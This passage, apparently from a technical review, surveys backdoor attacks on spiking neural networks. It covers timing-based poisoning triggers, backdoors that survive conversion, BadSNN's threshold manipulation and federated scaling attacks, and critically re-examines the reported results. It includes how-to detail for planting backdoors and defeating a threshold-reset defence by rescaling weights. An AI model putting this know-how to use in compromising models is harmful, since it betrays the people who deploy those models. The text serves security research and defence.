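Miah and colleagues tested the triggers on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101 and gave the poisoned samples false labels. With 10% of the whole training set poisoned, nearly every setting reached an attack success rate of about 100%. The exception was r = 1.2, which drops only one frame and reached between 96% and 97.6%. Clean accuracy was unaffected on N-MNIST and usually fell by one to three percentage points on the other datasets.

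Jitter lowered clean accuracy more on N-Caltech101, by about 7, 4 and 9 points with three, four and five swaps. Miah and colleagues think aggressive reordering disrupts what the network learns. But with ten frames, three or more swaps exchange only neighbouring frames, so no frame moves by more than one step. The network may instead struggle to tell jittered recordings from clean ones and sometimes treat a clean input as triggered.

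Lower poisoning rates separate the triggers more clearly. These are the ASRs on CIFAR10-DVS, with counts that assume the usual 9,000 training samples.

| Poisoning rate | Recordings | Rate, r = 0.1 | Latency, d = 1 | Jitter, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 100% | 75.7% | 52.2% |
| 2% | 180 | 100% | 98.5% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 450 | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 900 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The rate trigger's 100% success rate with only 90 recordings doesn't show how few samples a subtler change of speed would need. At r = 0.1, all ten frames are copies of frame 0, so the recording never changes. A network can easily learn to recognise that, and so could a person who played the recording.

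The number of frames also affects the attack. With 20 frames instead of 10, a one-frame delay is a smaller part of the recording, and the attack's ASR on CIFAR10-DVS fell to 76%. A provider who expects 10 frames could therefore plant a weaker backdoor than intended if the victim uses 20.

### Several targets from one dataset

When Miah and colleagues linked five versions of one trigger to five target classes, at an overall poisoning rate of 20%, they found these average ASRs:

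| Trigger | N-MNIST | N-Caltech101 | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 99.96% | 99.71% | 99.52% |
| Rate | 97.98% | 78.93% | 65.79% |
| Jitter | 67.22% | 68.09% | 58.18% |

Latency still worked with nine targets on CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, but less well on N-MNIST. Jitter had trouble on N-Caltech101 even with just three targets, and its average success rate stayed near 66% as the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 50%. Two triggers that worked and one that always failed would give about that average, and more poisoned data wouldn't help in that case. Miah and colleagues don't report the result for each trigger in this test.

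They also combined five triggers in one network: two delays, two speeds and one jitter pattern, each linked to its own class. On CIFAR10-DVS, poisoning 20% of the training data (1,800 recordings, or about 360 per target class) gave every trigger an ASR of at least 95%. Clean accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 71% for a clean network. At a 5% poisoning rate, the two speed triggers still worked on more than 96% of inputs, but the one-frame delay worked on only 34.6% and jitter on 18.8%.

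### Retiming a live stream

These experiments used finished recordings, but a live stream has no first or last frame until the victim's software cuts a window out of it. If every event arrives late, the window still contains an ordinary sequence. To produce the latency trigger, the attacker must repeat the first frame, which requires control over the camera's output or the software that prepares it.

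A person in front of the camera can't produce the same trigger by standing still for a moment, because the network would receive a nearly empty frame instead of a second copy of frame 0. Moving faster doesn't reproduce the rate trigger either, because fast movement puts more events into each frame, while the trigger skips frames. Pausing or speeding up might still activate the backdoor, but Miah and colleagues did not test this.

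Some of the triggers also need frames that haven't been recorded yet. One jitter swap puts frame 5 at step 0, so the attacker has to hold back the stream for half the recording. Speeding up playback also requires later frames. Delays and slower playback reuse only earlier frames, so malicious software could apply them as events come in. If the victim's system waits for a complete recording before classifying it, the attacker has time to apply any of the triggers.

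However, an attacker who can rewrite the stream could also replace it with an old recording of the target class, which requires no backdoor. Unlike replacement, retiming keeps the real scene in the data, which matters if someone else is watching.

### Poisoning with correct labels

The square and timing triggers described above rely on false labels. A clean-label attacker instead alters only samples that already belong to the target class. This attack is harder to make work. When a recording of clapping with a trigger is labelled "waving", only the trigger explains the label. If the recording really shows waving, the network can learn the label from the gesture and ignore the trigger.

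At least one backdoor attack on SNNs tampers only with the training data. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) present it in *Temporal Poisoning*, published in July, as the first of its kind to their knowledge. The attack also changes only the timing of events, and it was published two months before Miah and colleagues called *T-Backdoor* the first purely temporal backdoor attack on SNNs.

Riaño and colleagues give every event a new time φ(t) in a recording of length Δ, and keep its pixel and polarity:

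Concentrate: φ(t) = t₀ + (w/Δ)·t

Front-load: φ(t) = Δ·(t/Δ)^γ, with γ > 1

Shift: φ(t) = (t + δ) mod Δ

Concentrate squeezes the whole recording into a short burst of length w that starts at t₀. Front-load moves events towards the start, so with γ = 2 an event halfway through the recording moves to a quarter of the way through. Shift moves everything later and wraps the end around to the beginning. The experiments use 16 frames. Concentrate puts all events in one frame, front-load puts them in the first four, and shift moves them by eight frames, which swaps the two halves of the recording.

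The attack removes no events, so adding up all 16 frames gives exactly the same picture before and after it. A buyer who checks only these summed pictures and the labels would find nothing wrong. Playing the recordings would reveal the concentrate trigger immediately, because the whole scene passes in a sixteenth of the time.

The attack requires no access to the model, but the attacker must know how the victim divides recordings into frames. The researchers poisoned 10% of the target class on N-MNIST (592 recordings, about 1% of the whole training set) and CIFAR10-DVS (90 recordings, about 1%), and 50% on DVS128-Gesture (48 recordings, about 4%). The 10% and 50% rates look much larger than those in other papers because they are percentages of a single class.

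They also ran the control that many backdoor experiments lack, by applying the triggers to a network that had never seen poisoned data. These are the results for a convolutional SNN on N-MNIST:

| Trigger | Clean network chooses the target class | ASR after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 0.00% | 100% |
| Front-load | 0.53% | 69% |
| Shift | 1.18% | 22% |

The test excludes samples that already belong to the target class, so correct answers do not count towards the ASR. The low figures for the clean network show that the altered timing alone does not push recordings towards the target class, so the success comes from the poisoned training.

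Riaño and colleagues tested two architectures on each of the three datasets. At least one trigger reached 100% in five of the six cases, but the best trigger varied. For example, front-load reached 100% on CIFAR10-DVS with both networks, but not on N-MNIST with the convolutional network. An attacker with only one chance to supply data would have to guess which trigger to use. Clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the baseline on N-MNIST and held steady for the convolutional network on DVS128-Gesture, but fell further in the other three cases.

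The experiments trained the victim models on clean data first and added poisoned samples only in a later phase, for example after 54 of 64 epochs (passes through the data) on DVS128-Gesture. This schedule matches an attacker who contributes new recordings to an existing system. Riaño and colleagues expect that poisoned samples could appear at any stage, but the experiments did not test the case of someone who sells the original dataset, where the attack would have to work from the first epoch.

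The triggers are no easier to deliver than those in *T-Backdoor*. The front-load and shift triggers move late events to earlier times, so the attacker must record the stream before altering it. The concentrate trigger needs the whole recording for its burst. Riaño and colleagues state that their attack is entirely digital.

### Attacking a network before it becomes spiking

All of these experiments train SNNs directly. Jin and colleagues also poisoned networks that start out as conventional ones. They compared surrogate-gradient training, conversion, and a hybrid method that trains a conventional network, converts it and then continues training it as an SNN. They assume the attacker has access to more than the data, either as a malicious cloud service or as someone who publishes a model together with a dataset, but the attack itself works through poisoned samples.

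They used two standard architectures, VGG11 and ResNet18, and the ordinary image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. To feed a still image to an SNN, they repeated it at every time step. The trigger was a small square of white or random pixels. They used event data only for surrogate-gradient training, because the versions of conversion and hybrid training they studied can't learn from it.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ResNet18 gave these results:

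| Training method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradients | 72.6% | 96.5% |
| Conversion | 66.0% | 98.1% |
| Hybrid | 88.6% | 87.0% |

The hybrid method resisted the attack somewhat better but still failed on most triggered inputs. It was also far more accurate on clean inputs, so resistance is not the only difference between the methods. Surrogate-gradient training on images gave attack success rates above 90% with one type of neuron, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

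Jin and colleagues also conclude that SNNs are no safer than conventional networks and sometimes weaker. The second claim rests on small differences in attack success rate, of 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Poisoning lowered the conventional networks' clean accuracy by 10 to 13 points and the SNNs' by less than one, though the SNNs were over 20 points less accurate to begin with.

### Why a backdoor survives conversion

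Conversion keeps the trained weights and replaces each conventional unit with an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its input without a leak. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs any positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A spiking neuron with a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.3 fires about 30 times in 100 steps, so its firing rate matches the ReLU's output of 0.3. With a negative input, it never fires. The converted network therefore responds to inputs, including those with the trigger, in roughly the same way as the original.

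The original and converted networks differ partly because a spiking neuron can fire at most once per time step. To keep activity within that limit, the person doing the conversion runs reference data through the network and scales each layer's weights or thresholds. Conversion methods vary in how they choose the scale.

Jin and colleagues use the migration rate, which is the SNN's ASR divided by the original network's, to measure how much of the backdoor survives. They report that it can exceed 99%, and their tables support this for some methods. The figures below are for CIFAR-10. Spike-Norm and MaxNorm are methods of choosing the scale.

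| Poisoning rate | Conversion, Spike-Norm | Conversion, MaxNorm | Hybrid, poisoned data throughout | Hybrid, clean data from conversion on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63.1% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| 4% | 84.2% | 99.8% | 87.0% | 20.3% |
| 8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 88.4% | 19.4% |
| 12% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 89.3% | 17.1% |
| 18% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.9% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 91.0% | 20.5% |

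MaxNorm exceeded 99% at all ten rates tested, but Spike-Norm did so at only two (12% and 18%). MaxNorm also significantly reduced VGG11's accuracy, so a victim who tries several methods might reject the one that best preserves the backdoor.

The last column suggests that clean data removes most of the backdoor. With the hybrid method, the average migration rate falls from 89.1% with poisoned data to 23.6% with clean data. Jin and colleagues describe the fall as starting from 92.21%, but that is the average for plain conversion with Spike-Norm. The 23.6% is an overestimate of what survived, because a clean network assigns about 10% of triggered images to the target class anyway.

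One passage in the paper contradicts the table by listing the version with clean data among those with an ASR above 85%. It then says the repairing effect of clean data lowered the ASR of a version that uses poisoned data in that step. The paper probably swaps the names of the two versions. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of clean reference data from that of clean training afterwards, so either could have weakened the backdoor.

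For plain conversion, Jin and colleagues always used the poisoned dataset as reference data. A victim who trains on images from a malicious dataset provider will probably also use them for the conversion. An attacker who publishes only a trained conventional network can't count on the victim using poisoned reference data. With clean reference data, the scaling might cut off unusually strong responses to the trigger, although the weights that recognise the trigger would remain.

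An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in an SNN without knowing that anyone will build an SNN. They could poison an ordinary image dataset, and if a victim trained a network on it and later converted that network to an SNN to save power, the SNN would contain the backdoor. The evidence covers only square triggers on still images. The timing triggers could not be planted this way, because an ordinary image classifier takes a single picture as input and cannot learn the order of frames.

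## What does control over training add?

An attacker who trains the network can do everything a dataset provider can. They can also write the loss function, change the neurons during training, and choose which version of the network to hand over.

### Hired trainers and model publishers

In *Sneaky Spikes*, a client has a dataset but no graphics cards to train on, so it sends the data and the architecture to a cloud service, which is the attacker, and receives a trained network. In Li and colleagues' scenario, the attacker develops a network independently and offers it to others, who download it because they cannot train their own.

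| | Training service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the training data | The client | The attacker |
| Who chooses the architecture | The client | The attacker |
| Who runs the training | The attacker | The attacker |
| What the recipient never sees | The training run and any poisoned samples | The training run and all the training data |
| What the recipient can check | Accuracy on a separate test set, and whether the architecture is the one they asked for | Weights and internal activity, perhaps with a few unlabelled recordings |

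The recipient of a downloaded model is in a weaker position than the client. Without labelled recordings, they cannot measure clean accuracy and have to trust the publisher's figure. An attack that lowers accuracy by five or ten percentage points might fail with the client but succeed with the recipient.

Unlike a training service, which at least knows its client, the publisher may not know who downloads the model or where it runs.

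### A trigger generated for each recording

The static, moving and smart triggers in *Sneaky Spikes* are squares that a data supplier could add to the training data. The fourth trigger, which Abad and colleagues call dynamic, uses the attacker's control over training. A second network generates a different pattern for every sample and every frame.

The second network is a spiking autoencoder, which compresses its input through several layers and then expands it back to the original size. Engineers often train autoencoders to remove noise, using pairs of noisy and clean images. The attacker has no equivalent pairs because they don't yet know the right trigger for each recording. Abad and colleagues therefore train the autoencoder and the classifier together, using the classifier's outputs to steer the autoencoder toward patterns that work.

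Writing g for the autoencoder and x for a clean recording, the triggered recording is x + g(x). The autoencoder's weights v minimise:

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + g(xᵢ; v); w), ŷ), with every value of g(xᵢ; v) between −γ and γ

The classifier's weights w minimise:

Σᵢ [α·L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + (1 − α)·L(f(xᵢ + g(xᵢ; v); w), ŷ)]

L is the mean squared error, y the correct label and ŷ the target label. The first objective rewards the autoencoder only for fooling the classifier. The second combines the classifier's normal task with the attacker's. Training therefore adjusts both networks to create the same backdoor, whereas in an ordinary adversarial attack the classifier stays fixed.

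With a budget γ of 0.01, proposed changes of 0.4, −0.02 and 0.006 become 0.01, −0.01 and 0.006. These small changes can add up across a recording. A DVS128-Gesture recording in 16 frames has 16 × 2 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 values, so if one event counts as 1, the total change can be equivalent to up to 5,243 events.

Abad and colleagues tested values from 0.5 to 0.9 for the clean-task weight α, which would be 1 if the classifier trained only on clean data. Every recording appears in both terms of the loss, once clean and once triggered, so this attack has no poisoning rate in the usual sense. As a rough comparison, the triggered copies carry 10% of the total weight at α = 0.9, as they would in a dataset with 10% of its samples poisoned, and 50% at α = 0.5.

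| Dataset | ASR of the dynamic trigger | Where it was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 100% in every setting | – |
| DVS128-Gesture | At least 95% with α below 0.9 | α = 0.9 with γ = 0.01 |
| N-Caltech101 | 100% in most settings | γ = 0.01 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Lower than on the others, rising with γ | α = 0.9 with γ = 0.01 |

A larger budget raised the ASR on the harder datasets but lowered clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues recommend a small γ and a large α as the best compromise. That advice suits N-MNIST, but on DVS128-Gesture and CIFAR10-DVS following it leads towards the settings where the attack was weakest. They also picked the training epochs with the best scores, which a hired trainer can do too, but this makes the results somewhat better than those of a typical run.

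Li and colleagues later repeated the attack on DVS128-Gesture, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101. They trained ten networks per dataset, each with a different target class, and report an ASR of 100% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They report the same for static and moving squares, so the dynamic trigger didn't improve the success rate. In the user study in *Sneaky Spikes*, people couldn't see the dynamic trigger at a small budget, which is its advantage over the squares.

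### Why supplying data is not enough for the dynamic trigger

Improving the autoencoder's pattern requires calculating how the classifier's output would change if each value in the frame changed slightly. Only someone who can backpropagate through the classifier can calculate this, and the classifier changes at every training step. If a data supplier trained the autoencoder on a copy of the classifier instead, the victim's classifier would have to learn a faint pattern optimized for a different network.

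The file format is also an obstacle, because a recording from an event camera lists whole events. If the supplier delivers such recordings and the victim's software turns them into frames, the recordings cannot represent a change of 0.01. The supplier would have to deliver finished frames with fractional values, which a buyer could detect by checking whether the values are whole numbers.

The dynamic trigger requires more access than a fixed square after deployment as well as during training. The square is the same for every input, but with the dynamic trigger the attacker must read each new recording, pass it through the autoencoder and write fractional values into the frames before the classifier receives them.

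### Training the network under two sets of neuron settings

*BadSNN*, from February 2026, changes the neurons instead of the recordings, so the training samples stay unaltered and keep their correct labels.

The attacker first chooses two sets of neuron settings. In the main experiments, the normal threshold is 1 and the malicious one 1.5, with the same leak in both. The attacker then picks some samples that already belong to the target class and trains on them twice, once under each set. Writing s for the normal settings and s′ for the malicious ones, the loss amounts to:

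Σ L(f(x; w, s), y) over all training samples + Σ L(f(x; w, s′), ŷ) over the chosen samples of the target class

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. In the second, every sample is labeled with the target class, so the network can reduce the loss without using the image by learning to associate the activity produced by the malicious settings with that class. The attacker then needs a trigger, which is an input that causes similar activity without the malicious settings.

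The standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so the 5% ratio in the main experiment means 2,500 images, or half of the target class. On CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 images, a 1% ratio uses the whole class.

Miah and colleagues tested three triggers:

- The power trigger raises every pixel value to a power q. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and q is 2, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.25.
- The optimised trigger starts from DeepFool, an algorithm that finds a small change that pushes an image over the boundary between two classes. The attacker blends the result with the power trigger and searches for the blend that reaches the target class with the least change. A further network, a U-Net, then learns to produce such changes for new images.
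- For event data, the trigger is random noise. It adds a number between −0.03 and 0.03 to each value in each frame and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

Most values in an event frame are zero, and the cut-off removes the negative half of the noise added to them. The noise therefore raises each of these values by 0.0075 on average. Like the dynamic trigger, the noise consists of fractions that no event camera could record, but the attacker doesn't need a second network to make it.

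### Is the trigger really a matter of extra spikes?

To explain the attack, Miah and colleagues report that the power trigger makes the network produce more spikes than usual, and that the backdoored network associates such unusual activity with the target class.

The malicious threshold chosen in *BadSNN* doesn't fit this account well, because a higher threshold makes it harder for each neuron to fire. With the same inputs, the example neuron with β = 0.9 and W = 0.5 first fires at step 3 when the threshold is 1 and at step 5 when it is 1.5. Over the four time steps that *BadSNN* uses for its image networks, the neuron would fire once at the normal threshold and never at the malicious one. If the network were learning to link extra spikes to the target class, a lower malicious threshold should work better. But when Miah and colleagues tried 0.8, they found it very difficult to get both high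 clean accuracy and a high ASR, while 1.5 separated the two tasks well.

A deep network can behave differently from a single neuron because some weights are negative, so silence in one layer can allow neurons in the next to fire. It is therefore safer to say that the network links some kind of unusual activity to the target class. A defender's monitor that raises an alarm only when the spike count is high might miss the attack.

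The effect of the poisoning ratio is also hard to explain. The attack worked well on CIFAR-10 at ratios of 1%, 3% and 5%, but the ASR dropped significantly at 2% and 4%. Miah and colleagues call the relationship highly non-linear, but chance differences between training runs could produce the same pattern. Repeated runs at each ratio would show whether they did.

### What BadSNN achieved

The attacker can also choose a third threshold, for the network to use after delivery. This table shows the results at the three delivery thresholds that *BadSNN* reports. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

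| Dataset | Accuracy of a clean network | Delivery threshold | Clean accuracy | ASR, power trigger or noise | ASR, optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.34% | 1.10 | 87.22% | 77.79% | 82.65% |
| | | 1.15 | 51.22% | 98.71% | 95.47% |
| | | 1.20 | 11.94% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| GTSRB | 96.05% | 1.10 | 92.57% | 39.81% | 75.59% |
| | | 1.15 | 91.43% | 54.81% | 79.75% |
| | | 1.20 | 87.43% | 71.92% | 85.08% |
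| CIFAR-100 | 71.85% | 1.10 | 60.91% | 73.88% | 57.20% |
| | | 1.15 | 55.04% | 82.16% | 64.28% |
| | | 1.20 | 44.98% | 86.19% | 72.88% |
| N-MNIST | 96.06% | 1.10 | 94.06% | 100% | – |
| | | 1.15 | 93.04% | 100% | – |
| | | 1.20 | 92.19% | 100% | – |

The highest ASRs on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of a backdoor, because a network that gave the target label to every image, with or without a trigger, would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. The attacked network comes very close to those figures at a threshold of 1.20. At 1.15 it misclassifies nearly half of all clean images, and Miah and colleagues don't report how many of these it assigns to the target class. Only the result at 1.10 shows a usable backdoor. The network misclassifies at most 13% of clean images at that threshold, so the trigger must be responsible for most of the 82.65% ASR.

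The power trigger is better evidence of a backdoor than the optimised one, which relies on DeepFool, a method that also fools untouched networks. The power trigger is a fixed formula that does not depend on the network's weights, yet it still reached 77.79%.

Conventional poisoning did better on the same kinds of network. Miah and colleagues compared *BadSNN* with several older attacks, all at a poisoning ratio of 5%. BadNets adds a small patch to the image, and the blended attack mixes in a faint second image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both before any defence.

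| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | BadSNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% / 100% | 89.9% / 99.7% | 87.2% / 82.7% |
| GTSRB | 87.1% / 80.8% | 93.3% / 96.7% | 87.4% / 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% / 100% | 71.1% / 98.5% | 61.2% / 74.2% |

The blended attack beat *BadSNN* on both measures on all three datasets, and it needs only the training data. For Miah and colleagues, the advantages of *BadSNN* are that it resists pruning and fine-tuning and leaves the training inputs unchanged. Unchanged inputs are of limited use in the two usual scenarios, because neither the client of a training service nor the user of a downloaded model sees what the attacker trained on. They would help if someone audited the attacker's training data but not the training code.

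On event data, the success with N-MNIST did not carry over to harder datasets. In *T-Backdoor*, the same three researchers ran their earlier attack again for comparison:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 94.06% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 62.66% | 8.44% |
| N-Caltech101 | 64.00% | 0.44% |

With ten classes, 8.44% is no better than chance, so the backdoor failed on CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101. In the same comparison, a static square reached 100% and 98.42% on these datasets. The N-MNIST result matches the earlier one at a threshold of 1.10, which suggests the researchers reused that threshold. Other settings might work better on the harder datasets, but the evidence so far that *BadSNN* works on event data comes from N-MNIST, the easiest dataset in the field.

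### Who sets the threshold after delivery?

Miah and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs a third threshold, between the normal and malicious settings. The attack is strongest at the malicious setting, but the network is no longer useful there, while the normal setting gives higher clean accuracy and a weaker attack. The attacker must find the intermediate value and make sure that the victim's network runs with it.

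Being able to choose the neuron settings is separate from controlling training. A publisher who supplies the code or a configuration file along with the weights can probably do both. A training service may not be able to choose the settings if the client's description of the architecture already fixes them. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the publisher shares only the trained weights. These don't fully determine a spiking network, so the user must get the threshold separately. A user who loads the weights into their own code with the usual threshold of 1 would unknowingly undo the attacker's choice of threshold.

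It is unclear how well the attack works at a threshold of 1. *BadSNN* says only that it is less effective, and its main results give clean accuracy at that setting but no ASR. On GTSRB, the power trigger's ASR drops quickly as the threshold is lowered, from 71.92% to 39.81%, and linear extrapolation would put it at about 10% at 1.0. The optimised trigger's ASR falls much more slowly, and the same method would put it at about two-thirds. These are rough guesses from three points, but there is reason to expect the difference, since the attacker trains the optimised trigger against the network at its normal settings.

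Resetting the threshold to 1 is therefore an obvious defence to try. It should cost nothing in accuracy:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy at 1.10 | Clean accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.22% | 87.68% |
| GTSRB | 92.57% | 93.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.91% | 65.19% |
| N-MNIST | 94.06% | 95.10% |

Neither *BadSNN* nor *T-Backdoor* tests this defence, and no other published work appears to. Letting the network learn its own leak doesn't provide the same protection. When Miah and colleagues used neurons with a learned leak and changed only the threshold, the attack was still strong at a threshold of 1.15, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was considerably better than with ordinary neurons.

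A careful attacker could also make the reset useless. In the neuron's equation, the potential grows in proportion to the weights. Dividing the threshold and every weight by 1.1 divides the potential by 1.1 as well, so the neuron fires at exactly the same steps as before:

U[t]/1.1 = β·U[t−1]/1.1 + (W/1.1)·X[t] − S[t−1]·(1.1/1.1)

The attacker could deliver a network with a threshold of 1.0 and slightly smaller weights that behaves just like one with a threshold of 1.10. The same holds for neurons that reset to zero, if the attacker also scales biases and any shortcut connections into the neuron. A user who checked the threshold would find the usual value, and resetting it would change nothing. To recover the original behaviour, the user would have to lower the threshold to about 0.91, and they would need labelled data to find that value by seeing where accuracy peaks. Miah and colleagues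 don't discuss this rescaling. If the attacker controls the weights, the attack needs less control after delivery than they assume.

### What each permission gained over poisoned data

| Permission | What it gained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a trigger generator alongside the classifier | A separate trigger for each sample, invisible to people at a small budget | Weaker attacks on harder datasets at that budget, and more access to the input after deployment |
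| Setting the weight of each task and choosing the final version | Direct control over the balance between clean accuracy and ASR | Little, though a data supplier can achieve some of this through the poisoning rate |
| Changing neuron settings during training | A backdoor without altered or mislabelled training samples | Lower ASR than the blended attack on images, and failure on two of three event datasets |
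| Choosing the threshold after delivery | Higher ASR | Lower clean accuracy, and a visible setting unless the attacker rescales the weights |

An attacker needs none of these permissions to reach a high success rate. Poisoned data alone brings the ASR close to 100% on the common event datasets, whether the trigger is a square or a change in timing. Control over training mainly improves concealment, though a hired trainer can do without much of it. Such an attacker may care more about being able to prepare for a defence, for example by keeping the backdoor out of a layer that the client is likely to prune.

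## How does federated learning change what an attacker can see and control?

In federated learning, many devices train one network together without sharing their recordings. An attacker who takes over one of these devices runs the training there and can return any weights they like, which a dataset provider cannot do. Unlike a hired trainer, they do not decide the finished network's weights, because a server combines their weights with those from the other devices.

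### Federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current global network to a random selection of devices, each device trains a copy on its own data, and the server combines the results. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the combining step as:

G′ = G + (η/n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

G and G′ are the global weights at the start and end of the round. Device i returns weights Lᵢ, so its update is Lᵢ − G. The sum runs over the m devices selected for the round, out of n in total, and η is a step size that the server sets. If η equals n/m, G′ is the unweighted average of the weights that the m devices return.

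This attacker controls the device's data, its training settings and the weights it returns, and can change all of these from one round to the next. They cannot see the other devices' data or alter how the server combines updates. However, they receive the complete global network each time the server selects their device. This white-box access lets them check whether their backdoor has survived since they were last selected. They could also calculate gradients through the network, so the trigger generator in *Sneaky Spikes* is more practical for them than for a data supplier.

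The attacker can't be sure of taking part in any given round. If the server picks 5 of 50 devices at random each round, a single malicious device has a 10% chance of being picked in a round and a 35% chance of never being picked in ten rounds. Even with eight malicious devices, a round has a 40% chance of including none of them.

Test-time access is no easier than in the earlier scenarios. Every device receives the finished network, but the attacker can add a digital trigger only to data on devices they control, and fooling their own device gains them little. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoid this problem with backdoors that respond to ordinary features of a scene, so nobody has to edit the picture. In one test, the network labels cars with racing stripes as birds.

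### How averaging dilutes an update and scaling restores it

Suppose ten devices take part in a round and one is malicious. Two weights in the global network, A and B, are both 0.50. The attacker wants to raise A to 0.90, because that makes the network respond to the trigger, and to leave B unchanged. The nine honest devices return 0.50 for both, which is roughly what happens late in training, when their changes mostly cancel out.

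If the attacker returns 0.90 for weight A, the average is (9 × 0.50 + 0.90)/10 = 0.54, so averaging removes nine-tenths of the change. To get the full change, the attacker multiplies the difference from the global network by ten and returns 0.50 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.50, which brings the average to 0.90.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues derive the general rule by setting G′ to the network X that the attacker wants and solving for what they must send. If the honest updates cancel out, the answer is:

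L ≈ G + γ(X − G), with γ = n/η

An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the scaling factor γ a little each time they take part and measure how well the backdoor works. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 with a conventional network and 100 devices, ten of them selected per round. One malicious device, selected once, immediately brought the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%, and the accuracy then gradually declined. Poisoned data without scaling failed in the same test. With repeated attacks, scaling let an attacker with 1% of the devices do as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%.

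*Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning* (Abad, Picek and Urbieta, 2024), which presents the first attack on federated SNNs with event data, describes the scaling differently. In its description, the attacker multiplies the local model by n/n̂, where n̂ is the number of malicious devices. Taken literally, this scales the whole network instead of its difference from the global model.

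| What the attacker returns | Weight A: sent | Weight A: average | Weight B: sent | Weight B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled network | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference multiplied by 10 | 4.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole network multiplied by 10 | 9.00 | 1.35 | 5.00 | 0.95 |

Scaling the whole network overshoots on weight A and nearly doubles weight B, which the attacker had no reason to change. Spiking neurons are sensitive to this because their thresholds stay the same. The example neuron with β = 0.9 and a threshold of 1 fires once in five steps with a weight of 0.5, but three times with a weight of 0.95. If the attacker did this in every round, the weights would keep growing. Abad and colleagues may just have described the scaling imprecisely, since they cite the earlier attack as their model.

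The scaling factor also differs. In Abad and colleagues' setup, the server averages over the selected devices, but the attacker scales its update by the total number of devices. With 5 of 50 devices selected, one attacker would need a factor of 5 but uses 50. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also scale by the total, but their server divides by the total, so the two cancel. They found that a larger factor than necessary did not break their word-prediction network, though nobody knows whether the same holds for spiking networks.

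### Time Bandits

Abad and colleagues' main attack, Time Bandits, divides the trigger among several malicious devices by time. For K attackers and recordings of Ω frames, attacker k adds the trigger only to frames ω where:

(k − 1)·Ω/K < ω ≤ k·Ω/K

The trigger is a static square in the top-left corner. The experiments use 16 frames, so with two attackers, one puts the trigger in the first eight frames and the other puts it in the last eight. With eight attackers, each puts it in two frames. At test time, the trigger appears in all 16 frames. Each attacker mislabels its triggered recordings and has one for every ten clean recordings.

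They tested N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and DVS128-Gesture with 10, 25 or 50 devices, selecting 10%, 50% or all of them in each round, and averaged each result over four runs. These are the ASRs when every device took part in every round:

| Dataset | Devices | One attacker, unscaled | One attacker, scaled | Two attackers | Four attackers | Eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 10 | 30.38% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
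| | 50 | 9.74% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 10 | 29.60% | 99.60% | 100% | – | – |
| | 50 | 9.27% | 48.53% | 60.77% | 100% | 100% |
| DVS128-Gesture | 10 | 7.75% | 17.59% | 11.81% | – | – |
| | 50 | 6.94% | 16.44% | 32.29% | 55.38% | 84.38% |

Scaling makes the largest difference on N-MNIST, where one attacker is enough. The gesture dataset is harder to attack, probably because it is so small. If 50 devices share its 1,176 training recordings equally, each device has about 24, so each attacker has about two triggered recordings. Eight attackers together have about 19, while a single attacker among 50 devices on N-MNIST has about 120.

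Abad and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for any attacked network, so a high ASR could mean that scaling has damaged the network, as the highest threshold in *BadSNN* did on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, they report that clean accuracy on DVS128-Gesture falls from 91.7% on a single device to 71.9% with ten devices and 50.4% with 50. The 84.38% ASR therefore comes from a setting in which the network misclassifies about half its inputs even without an attack. In the ten-device setting, where the network is more accurate, two attackers reached an ASR of 11.81%, close to the 9.1% expected by chance with 11 classes.

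Random selection makes the results erratic. With ten devices and 10% selected, the server picks one device per round, so there is no averaging for scaling to counteract. This fits the N-MNIST results, where the ASR was 38.59% without scaling and 39.98% with it. With 50 devices and 10% selected, two attackers reached 100% on N-MNIST, but four reached only 7.86% and eight only 7.49%. Abad and colleagues attribute such failures to attackers not being selected in later rounds, which lets honest updates erase the backdoor. But an average of 7.49% means that all four runs failed, and the chance that none of the eight attackers was selected in the last round of any run is below 3%, unless the runs drew the devices in the same order.

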